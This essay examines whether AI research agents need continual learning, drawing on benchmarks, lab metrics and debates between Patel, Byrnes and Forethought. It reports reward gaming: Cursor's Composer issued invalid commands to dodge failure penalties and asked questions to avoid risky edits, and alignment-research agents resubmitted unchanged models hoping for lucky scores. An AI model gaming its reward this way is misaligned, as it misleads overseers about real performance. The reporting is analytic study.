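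User reactions are harder to interpret than a test result, and Cursor's model Composer twice found ways to exploit its reward. Cursor at first discarded attempts that contained an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failure by issuing invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed and changed the reward both times, partly because users respond quickly, usually within an hour of an edit.

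Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Research is an extreme case. Cursor's signal is noisy, so it needs large batches of data, which it can get from millions of interactions. A research group with 50 results a year cannot average out the noise this way, and it might take years to notice that its model had learned to avoid risky experiments.

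### Observation, action and a controller

Engineers chose the rewards, data and tests in all these systems. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that AI will not learn autonomously until machines take over this work. Their proposal has three parts. System A learns by observing, as a language model does in pretraining. System B learns from the results of its actions, as in reinforcement learning. System M, the controller, selects what to attend to, when to observe, act or practise from memory, and which signals to learn from.

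The Glasgow team combined all three when it learned to measure sapphire. It watched Checkhov, experimented alone and decided when another visit would be more useful than further experiments.

Learning by observing and learning by acting compensate for each other's weaknesses. A learner that only observes has trouble telling causes from correlations and cannot seek out the data it lacks, while one that only acts needs a great many attempts and a well-defined reward. A learner that does both can build a model of the world from observation and use it to predict the results of many actions without trying them. It can then choose the actions that would produce the data that improves the model most.

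Dupoux and colleagues say that in current AI development, System M consists of research scientists, engineers and students. They propose to replace it with a fixed controller that monitors a few internal signals, such as uncertainty and prediction error, and connects the other parts accordingly. An outer process resembling evolution would design the controller by simulating a learner's whole life, measuring how well the learner did, adjusting the starting design and repeating. This would repeat the problem of sparse rewards on a much larger scale, because each life would provide just one data point and the process might need millions of lives.

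The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and it estimates that fully autonomous learning across many fields is probably decades away. Its claim that models learn essentially nothing once deployed is true of frozen weights but too strong for the whole system. With its weights unchanged, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by choosing its own actions, which is a good part of what System M is supposed to do. Parts of a controller also exist in simple form. One is TTT-Discover's rule for picking which old solution to improve, though people wrote that rule and it applies only within a single problem.

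### Who decides what to practise

A developer can give a research system thousands of practice problems with known answers, but doesn't know that one research group's method fails with long names. The group knows this, but probably doesn't have time to build a training environment for every weakness it notices. The system could find its own weaknesses while it works and practise on them at night.

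The system would do better to practise where its predictions are improving fastest than where they are worst. If some scores vary at random, they will stay unpredictable, and the system could practise on them forever. Suppose its prediction error for compensating parts falls from 0.8 to 0.5 over ten practice runs, while its error for the random scores stays at 0.9. It should then continue with the compensating parts. Dupoux and colleagues mention such learning progress among the signals a controller could use.

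But a system that both chose and graded its own exercises could raise its scores by choosing easy ones or grading generously. Composer's broken commands were a mild version of this, and people watching from outside the training process discovered them. For now it seems best to let a research system propose what to practise while people control how it is graded. The group could let its model design new exercises each night and test it once a week on small networks it has never seen, whose parts have functions known only to the group.

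## What AI systems without continual learning have achieved in research

Models with fixed weights already reproduce published results, speed up training programs and help prove theorems, but in 2026 they did badly when researchers gave them open-ended questions to answer alone. Whether continual learning would fix such failures depends on what causes them.

### Three explanations for a failure

Suppose the invented group asks an agent to use its overwriting method, and the agent returns misleading scores because it chose newspaper text for the reference sentences. The agent may have lacked knowledge, in which case a sentence explaining why newspaper text misleads should solve the problem. Or it may have had that sentence in its context window and used newspaper text anyway, because that text was easy to get and the high scores looked like a discovery. That would be poor judgement, and more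 information probably wouldn't help. Or the agent may have found the mistake itself in March and repeated it in April, which would be a failure to improve with experience.

To tell whether an agent improves with experience, an examiner has to give it several related projects and compare its later work with that of a fresh copy. Continual Learning Bench measures gain this way on shorter tasks, but most tests of AI research don't.

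Poor judgement is harder to interpret because people get much of their judgement from experience. Researchers usually learn to distrust an exciting score after believing one that turned out to be wrong. A model might need similar experience, but its developer could provide that in training before release. Poor judgement in a current model is therefore weak evidence that models have to keep learning after release.

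### Timed contests and time horizons

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems such as making a program run faster without changing its results. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Forethought's *Will AI R and D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* describes the same pattern on some tasks.

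Each expert in RE-Bench had eight hours on a problem, and METR estimated the 32-hour score by taking the best of four attempts. The agents' hours were also split across many separate attempts. RE-Bench is therefore fair evidence that people got further than agents within one working day, but it doesn't show that people kept learning after the agents had stopped, or what either would carry over to the next problem.

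Agents have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic tests internally how much a model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview had made the code about 52 times faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control*. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours for a fourfold gain. Another test, CORE-Bench, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to about as high as the benchmark can measure fifteen months later. Both improvements came from successive models, each with weights its developer had trained before release.

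METR's best-known measure is now the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and k is 1, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, 50% of 16-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. METR put Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic notes is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on time horizons had sped up, apparently because of models trained to reason at length before answering.

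The formula has no term for earlier tasks, because the model starts each task afresh. If an agent with a 16-hour horizon attempts ten similar 16-hour tasks in separate sessions, its chance of success is 50% on every one. A person who needs 16 hours for the first might need five for the tenth. A long horizon requires some learning within a task, since an agent that forgot its failed attempts would keep repeating them, but it isn't evidence that the agent improves from one task to the next.

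The human times also come mostly from skilled people who are new to the material. When METR tested this on its own software in 2025, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix a problem as the people who maintained the code. If that ratio held more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an experienced maintainer about one to three hours. An agent can therefore match a newcomer on such a task and still be far behind someone who has spent years on the project.

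### Two rejected papers

Tasks in a time-horizon test come with a clear goal, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on open-ended questions from two papers that research groups had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. Since the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them on the web.

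For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, GPUs for experiments and full web access. It could start subagents, keep a research log and request automatic reviews of its drafts. One of the original authors then graded its paper as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faulty computing environments. People stepped in only to handle logistics, such as a software bug, and to ask the agents to spend more time on the drafts and write more clearly. Most of the coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. Both reviewers were impressed with the agents' surveys of earlier work and found the agents' first hypotheses much like their own early ideas. But the finished papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

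Kirgis and colleagues describe five recurring problems. The table matches each with the explanation that seems to fit it best.

| Problem | What happened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | The agents gave up ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data | Poor judgement |
| Superficial revision | The automatic reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats | Poor judgement |
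| No fresh start | Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day | Poor judgement |
| Unused resources | Both agents left over half of their model budget unspent, and one stopped seven hours early | Poor judgement, or not knowing how much an agent can do in an hour |
| Forgotten instructions | The agents acknowledged rules about length and exploration time, then broke them | Losing information during the project |

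Surprisingly little of this is due to missing knowledge. The agent working on tables, for example, tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal workings. When all six failed, it concluded that nothing inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent's automatic reviewer had made essentially the same objection, but among many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight.

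The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It tried the first of three methods, saw some encouraging results and ignored the other two. An experienced researcher might also do this, but would probably go back to the other two when the reviews stayed bad.

A student whose first paper failed for these reasons would probably do better next time. Kirgis and colleagues didn't give an agent a second project with a memory of its first, so their study can't show whether it would improve too. They did try to pass on lessons from earlier runs. Agents in trial runs had explored too little, so the researchers added a rule that an agent could not start writing for 48 hours unless a subordinate agent judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents in the main runs still settled too early. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents'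 software after reading records of the trial runs. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them solved the main problems. These written lessons didn't fix the agents' poor judgement. Nobody tried training the weights on the same experience, which might have worked better.

The paper also cites a clearer failure to improve with experience. Researchers at Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complicated board game and write notes on what they had learned. After 30 attempts, the models were no better at the game.

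Lost context probably wasn't the main cause of the rejections. A software bug forced the agent working on tables to restart 14 times and the other agent five times, and each restart erased some of what the agent had been reading, but the two papers had much the same flaws. The agents did lose track of instructions when their context was condensed, which better memory could plausibly fix, but even a paper of the right length would still have been rejected.

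Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their interpretation. The original authors also spent far longer on their work and used more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found more realistic data but spent its whole model budget in just over two days, ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. Later models may do better, but the repeat makes it less likely that a quirk of one model or program caused the failures.

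### Ten alignment failures

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better at research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models, including deception, obeying disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

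Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the results so far, proposed a training method and wrote it up. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. It then started again in a fresh session, with a file recording what it had tried. The agents also shared their code and results on a forum. Their weights were fixed, but the files and forum posts gave them a substantial record of earlier attempts.

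A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved, much like the normalised gain in Continual Learning Bench. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, multiplying them together and taking a root. If a method scores 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 0.28 but the geometric mean is 0.2. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved gets an overall score of zero, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

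For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. The best methods mostly worked on larger models too. They reduced the behaviours but did not eliminate them. In one set of runs on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17% to 30% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents could see their scores and revise, whereas the people had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

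The agents do seem to have learned something during a run. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, which wouldn't happen if the agents were only making more random attempts. For two of the behaviours, they switched to a different type of training once it performed better, unlike the agents that kept working on their unpromising papers. Removing the forum lowered the score on sycophancy from 23.3% to 17.1%, although each figure comes from a single run.

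It is less clear that the agents learned a research technique. An agent that copies the best program on the forum and improves one line has built on experience, but the knowledge is in the program. A better test would give agents that had finished researching sycophancy a new project on deception, with and without their old notes. If the notes helped them choose methods faster or abandon bad ones sooner, the agents would have gained something more general than a good program.

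The contrast with the rejected papers suggests that Opus 4.8 can use experience when it gets a score within the hour, but struggles when it has to judge for itself whether the work is good. Here, people set the standard of success by choosing the benchmarks. Even so, in 26 of the 1,601 methods, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

Some AI safety research has no benchmarks like these. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that some of it depends on vague questions whose answers are hard to check, so AI-written research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then be wrongly confident that a system is safe. The invented group's results with newspaper text contained an error of this type.

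### The laboratories' own measures

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

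According to OpenAI's figures, agents became more successful at tasks of several lengths between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figures also leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which may include much of the work that is hardest to judge. An intervention could involve supplying a missing fact, choosing a better experiment or repeating a correction from the week before. The figures don't separate these, although only a repeated correction would directly indicate that the agent had failed to learn.

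By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. But OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at solving problems with its internal research software. Several teams that held help sessions for researchers saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Much of the information the agents need is presumably private, so they can evidently make up for some missing knowledge by reading code and documents as they work.

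In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results less favourably. According to a summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argues that AI can still automate only short chunks of the research process. This could be true even as success rates rise, because agents could become more reliable at short tasks while people still decide how to combine them. OpenAI's data give his argument some support, since high-level planning was still a very small fraction of what its agents wrote.

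Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Level 0 means no AI involvement, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. At level 3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use without anyone's help. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at level 5.

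IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels of contribution. The 26% is hard to take at face value because Claude was used to assess its own contribution, but repeating the same method every few months could still reveal a trend.

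Even if the figure is right, the rise is not evidence that Claude learned on the job, because Anthropic introduced new models during those months and its staff probably became better at delegating. To isolate the effect of learning, the company would have to compare an agent that had worked there for months with a fresh copy of the same model on the same tasks.

Anthropic also tested research judgement directly. In 64% of cases, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher had taken. However, Tom's Hardware notes that the company had picked 129 moments where the researcher's choice left room for improvement. This selection favoured the models, so the result doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers in general.

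Outsiders can check few of these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it is unclear what Anthropic meant by a reported fourfold gain in productivity, or how carefully the company surveyed its staff. METR had access to more of Anthropic's data for a later report, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* cautions that METR's report relies on private data and on Anthropic's own index of AI ability. AI could speed up a laboratory this much even if no single agent improved with experience, as long as each new model was more useful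 than the last.

### Proofs and mathematical techniques

The most impressive results of 2026 are in mathematics. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether their solutions always remain smooth or can break down. *Is This the Singularity?* calls it one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Patel accepts the result and says the model took 88 hours.

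A start-up called Physical Superintelligence also proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had made in 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Jack Clark, who reports the proof in his newsletter, says the company's system ran an unreleased Anthropic model. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result.

If these proofs are correct, an AI system lacking experience in a field solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for years. But neither model is public, so outsiders can't be sure that its weights stayed fixed while it worked. TTT-Discover showed that training a model during a search can help it find better solutions, and a laboratory could do something similar on a much larger scale.

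A proof also differs from a technique. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he developed a method for showing that a large family of curves had a certain property. By 2001 other mathematicians had extended it to the whole class of curves. To do so, they had to understand why the method worked, find where it failed and repair it, much as the newcomer to the invented group does when she moves from names to sums.

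An AI system would do something comparable if it devised a method for one problem and, weeks later, recognised that the method would help with another. The two announcements are not evidence of that. Even a long series of proofs by one model might not be, since the model could work out the method again each time or already know it from pretraining. A stricter test would be to give the later problem to copies of the model with and without access to its earlier work.

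Patel now argues that AI research could progress as suddenly as mathematics did, because both fields reward great persistence. The ten alignment failures partly support his argument, since the agents made steady progress by trying one method after another. The two rejected papers suggest that persistence is less useful without a reliable check. A mathematician can test each step of a proof, but the agent studying tables of data could work for days on a conclusion that its evidence did not justify.

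## Whether continual learning is needed to match a human researcher

Patel's worry about continual learning, applied to research, amounts to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Matching a human researcher over many years requires acquiring techniques that did not exist at the start.
2. A deployed model with fixed weights cannot acquire such techniques, and keep them, well enough.
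3. Nothing else makes up for this.
4. So the model falls behind the researcher.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "falls behind" could mean several things. Suppose an agent works alongside the invented group, and its model's training data contained nothing about the group's version of the overwriting method. If the agent has to reread 50,000 tokens of notes in every session, its lack of continual learning raises the cost of its work. If it uses the method badly until its developer releases a new model next year, the lack of continual learning slows it down. If it could never use the method well, the lack of continual learning blocks it. Hardly anyone in the dispute denies that there is some added cost, and the main disagreement is over whether progress is ever blocked.

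### New techniques over a career

A model that already knows every published technique might accomplish a lot without learning new ones. A reader commenting on Steven Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argued that machine learning, statistics and performance engineering are so well developed that many easy improvements are available, and that AI systems could automate AI research without forming many new concepts. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with this reader about much else, but he also thinks that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do an eight-hour programming task by combining familiar pieces, without learning anything new.

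This objection is stronger for a project of a few weeks than for a career. The transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, dates from 2017. A researcher who started in 2015 had to learn it, and a model not updated since 2015 would contain no information about it. The first premise therefore seems right for AI research over ten years, though it may be wrong for a field that changes slowly.

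### Understanding a textbook in the context window

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games with its weights fixed, so the second premise must allow that such models can learn something. Byrnes's version concerns how deeply they can learn. He distinguishes keeping track of information from acquiring knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking that build on one another. His examples of real continual learning include AlphaZero, a program that went from random moves to expert play at board games by playing against itself, and a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert in some field by 35. He argues that no system of notes could replace those 20 years of learning.

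To test this, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text without linear algebra or anything derived from it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because almost every sentence in them connects one unfamiliar concept with another.

His reason is how a model processes text. As it computes a token, information passes up through the layers and never back down. Some concepts build on others, as eigenvectors do on matrix multiplication, and the number of layers limits how many such steps fit into one pass. After writing a token, the model starts the next pass from the bottom layer with the same weights. A student reading the same books, by contrast, changes as she reads, and after a few weeks the sentences begin to make sense.

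The reader replied that written reasoning removes this limit. A model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation that suits it, and then use that explanation's stored keys and values much as it would use updated weights. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that the explanations would only be more textbook pages, which the model would again have to understand in a single pass.

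Nobody has run the experiment, according to Byrnes. It would be difficult, since linear algebra appears throughout science and programming. As indirect evidence, he says models tend to fail on private software with many interrelated parts. But OpenAI's staff report that their agents are very good with the company's internal research software, which is some evidence against his claim.

Byrnes also doubts claims that fixed models have learned how to learn. Some papers report that a model trained on records of another program improving at a game then improves faster than that program did. He compares this to watching a friend take an hour to find an opponent's weak point in a video game, then beating the same opponent in five minutes. The viewer has learned what the weak point is without learning how to find one. A better test would use records that end before the program reached its best play,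 and check whether the model went on to play better than anything in them. Byrnes knows of no paper in which a model does this.

He doesn't infer the fourth step of the argument from any of this. In his post, he warns readers not to conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

### Ten years without retraining

Byrnes imagines sealing a population of geniuses in a data centre, with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of 100 years. He expects they would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that language models with frozen weights would not. In a shorter version of this thought experiment, 10,000 copies of a model spend ten years on a field that does not exist yet. They can run experiments, write programs and keep unlimited notes, but their weights stay frozen.

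At 50 tokens a second each, the copies would write about 160 trillion tokens, eight times the upper estimate for a pretraining dataset. A copy with a million-token context window could read only one part in 160 million of that at a time, so some copies would have to write summaries and textbooks for the others. Human scientists do the same, since nobody reads all the research in physics.

The early years would probably go well. The copies would start with everything in their training data, and they would need only one definition to use a new term. For example, they might call a part a "ghost" if it scores near zero because another part takes over its job. Suppose they then define a "relay" as a chain of ghosts, a "detour" as a relay that appears only in sums, and so on until the latest term rests on 40 earlier ones. A copy that meets this term can look up its definition, then the terms in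 that definition, one after another. At 50 tokens per lookup, the whole chain takes 2,000 tokens, or 40 seconds. The copy can carry out in writing the successive steps that its layers can't, so Byrnes's limit only slows it down here.

Looking things up helps less when a copy doesn't know what to look for. A researcher who had studied detours for years might see an odd table of scores and suspect one. A copy doesn't have the concept in its weights, so it has to get the idea from its notes. While the field has 500 concepts, the copy could compare each odd result with a complete list, because 500 descriptions of 200 tokens each come to only 100,000 tokens. With 50,000 concepts, the list would no longer fit in the copy's context window. The copies could write programs to spot familiar patterns, but if they trained a separate network to spot them, they would be storing new knowledge in weights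 after all.

The copies would probably produce more than a human group wherever a program could check the results, but they would probably fall behind in forming and recognising concepts, and the gap would grow as the field got deeper. This is a guess, because tests of research agents have lasted days rather than years, and later models may use their own notes much better. But it makes the second premise fairly plausible for a model that stays fixed for ten years.

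### Successive models

No leading developer keeps the same model for ten years, so the third premise is easier to dispute. A reader of Byrnes's post suggests treating ChatGPT as one system with many versions. On this view, the system has learned from complaints, corrections and ratings, slowly but in large steps, and its developers are part of the learning mechanism. A company that keeps releasing better models meets the broader definition of continual learning, even if its individual models do not.

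A technique reaches the next model in several stages. Someone discovers it and writes it up, then others use it and produce code, tutorials and corrections. The developer collects this text up to a cutoff date and trains a new model on it. The developer may also turn the technique into demonstrations for fine-tuning or practice problems for reinforcement learning, before testing and releasing the model.

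A comment on the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the knowledge cutoff of Claude Opus 4.6 as May 2025. Anthropic released the model about nine months later, in February 2026. Suppose every model comes out nine months after its cutoff, a new cutoff comes every six months, and the invented group published its method in June 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cutoff for Claude Opus 4.6 |
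| June 2025 | The group publishes its paper |
| November 2025 | Next cutoff, which includes the paper but little else about the method |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 comes out, knowing nothing of the paper |
| June 2026 | Other researchers have written code, tutorials and corrections |
| August 2026 | The first model trained on the paper comes out |
| November 2026 | First cutoff that includes the other researchers' work |
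| August 2027 | The first model trained on all of this comes out |

The paper reaches a model's weights after 14 months, and other people's experience with the method reaches them after 26 months. The delay would be shorter if the developer added recent material late in training, and an agent could meanwhile find the paper on the web and read it. A delay like this slows the system without blocking it, because the weights stay roughly a year or two out of date rather than falling further behind.

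Notes can cover much of the gap. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model with a window of a million tokens that does ten tasks a day. Each task needs half the window and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes that the model should always have in view. The other half of the window then fills up in

500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

after which a new model inherits the notes, shortens them and carries on. With only 1,000 tokens of notes a day in total, the space would last 500 days. The essay also proposes training models to write better notes, by scoring each note on how well fresh copies do with it on similar and unrelated tasks. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers a similar possibility and compares it to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings.

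*Prosaic Continual Learning* assumes that notes carry the information specific to a job and that new models supply any gains in intelligence. Byrnes would object that a new technique can be neither job-specific information nor a gain in intelligence. If the technique needs new concepts, notes about it may not make sense to the current model, and the next model will learn the concepts only if its training data contain good explanations of them.

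Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) explains why it may be hard to train AI systems to use techniques they invent. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of blog posts, answers and programs that use it in different ways. When an AI system invents something equally important, no such collection exists, and a few AI-written papers won't replace it. The system would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, but models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". AI systems might match people at using existing techniques but fall behind again when using ones that AI invented.

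Successive models can keep up with a field that people are advancing, because people write the training data. Whether they could advance a field without people is less certain. Byrnes predicts that a closed system of language models could not invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. A reader cited a recent system that improved at mathematics in roughly this way, though it probably hadn't invented new concepts. Byrnes pointed out that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for centuries without one.

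### Methods that nobody publishes

Before June 2025, the hypothetical group's method existed only in its notes and its members' heads, and many techniques are never published. Even published work can omit essential details, as it did with the TEA laser. A later model can't learn a technique from text that doesn't exist or that its developer never sees.

Companies also have reasons to keep their methods secret. Forethought notes that AI companies win business customers today by promising "we will never train on your data". It suggests that an AI company could still train on such data by paying so much that refusing would be foolish, or by training a separate model that only the data's owner may use. The second seems more likely for a research group with a valuable method. The group would then have a model that can use the method, but other copies of the AI would not gain that ability.

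Some knowledge is too local to be worth pooling, even when nobody hides it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem and he could easily train a model for it. But slides look different in each laboratory, and Patel argues, as he did about his video editors, that nobody has to build a training process for each task a person does.

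AI research is an exception because a developer owns the model, the unpublished methods and the records of how its staff use them, so it can train on all of these without outside permission. The third premise is therefore weaker for AI research at a leading company than for chemistry at a university.

### One update for every copy

When a developer trains a technique into a model, every copy of the model has it. If a technique takes a person three months to learn, a thousand people will spend a combined 250 years learning it. A model might therefore need far more examples than one person and still use fewer resources overall than a thousand people learning separately.

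A commenter on Patel's December essay develops this argument. Suppose a person learns a technique from 40 experiments lasting a week each, and a model needs 1,000 times as many. If 10,000 copies of the model each run four of the 40,000 experiments, they finish in a month, while the person takes most of a year. The copies are collectively faster, although each learns very little. The commenter adds that this wouldn't work for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars.

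Research is somewhere in between. Experiments on language models mainly need computing power, but 10,000 copies learning to measure sapphire would need 10,000 vacuum chambers. Running many copies may also be less useful than it seems, because they can all make the same mistake. If every copy chooses newspaper text for the reference sentences, all 40,000 experiments give misleading scores, and the update spreads the mistake to every copy. Independent researchers would be more likely to include someone who chose different text.

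Patel expects diminishing returns too. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work, but doubts that the millionth would see much that the others had missed. Still, he thinks pooled experience is the main reason to expect enormous effects once models can learn on the job. In his June 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he suggested that such a model could quickly become superintelligent without further improvements to its algorithms. If he is right, continual learning matters even more for surpassing researchers than for matching them.

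### Inventing a better learner

People who expect rapid progress sometimes argue that developers only need to train a superhuman AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn from experience. Patel calls this "super implausible" because people have worked on the problem for most of a century, and these AI researchers would lack a basic ability that children have.

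He also infers from the laboratories' behaviour that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. They pay for training environments that teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which would be pointless if a model could pick these skills up as people do. Dario Amodei gave Patel a different explanation in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said the aim is for training on many tasks to produce general ability. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and did much better.

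Forethought answers the main objection by arguing that a model's learning ability and its research ability can differ. It argues that when AI systems first match people at AI research, they will probably still learn less from each example but will be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. They could use those strengths to find a learning algorithm that needs as few examples as a person does. Forethought expects this algorithm to work well outside the data centre because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go.

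A fixed model may be able to invent a learning algorithm, since inventors don't need to have the ability they are inventing. The people who wrote AlphaZero, for example, could not have learned Go as well as it did. Learning algorithms are also fairly easy to score, because a program can measure how quickly they master tasks they haven't seen. Claude Opus 4.8 did well at another research task, reducing unwanted behaviours in small models, when it got a score within the hour. An algorithm meant to keep improving for years would take much longer to test, though researchers could simulate some of that experience.

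However, Forethought's argument starts at the point where a company would make as much progress with its AI systems alone as with its human researchers alone. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could delay that point, but says this wasn't its focus. Patel doubts that models without basic learning ability can reach it. Opus 4.8's two clear rejections for open-ended research give him some support, though they concern only one stage of a fast-changing technology.

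Forethought also argues that the extra work of mastering new ideas would not stop progress from accelerating. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each is still faster than the last. But this depends on the slowdown factor staying the same. If it grew by half at each stage, as ideas moved further from anything people had written about, each advance would take about 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought thinks the slowdown would disappear once the systems had learned to master unfamiliar concepts, and would be surprised if the whole process took more than twice as long.

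A less ambitious reply is that automated researchers only have to speed up ordinary progress. The comment on Patel's December essay describes a case where continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace. If models soon do almost all the programming and help analyse experiments, the last 5 to 15 of those years might shrink to one to three. Ryan Greenblatt expects AI research to be fully automated before AI matches the best people at learning from few examples. He thinks large amounts of computing power, specially built practice tasks and far more data than any person sees will make up the difference.

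Forethought and Greenblatt seem to have the stronger argument. Patel shows that it would be odd for a poor learner to invent a good one, but the AI systems trying to do so would have human researchers' published work and fast experiments, and better models would regularly replace them. His objection is stronger against the idea that today's systems could invent a good learner alone.

### Experience that cannot be hurried

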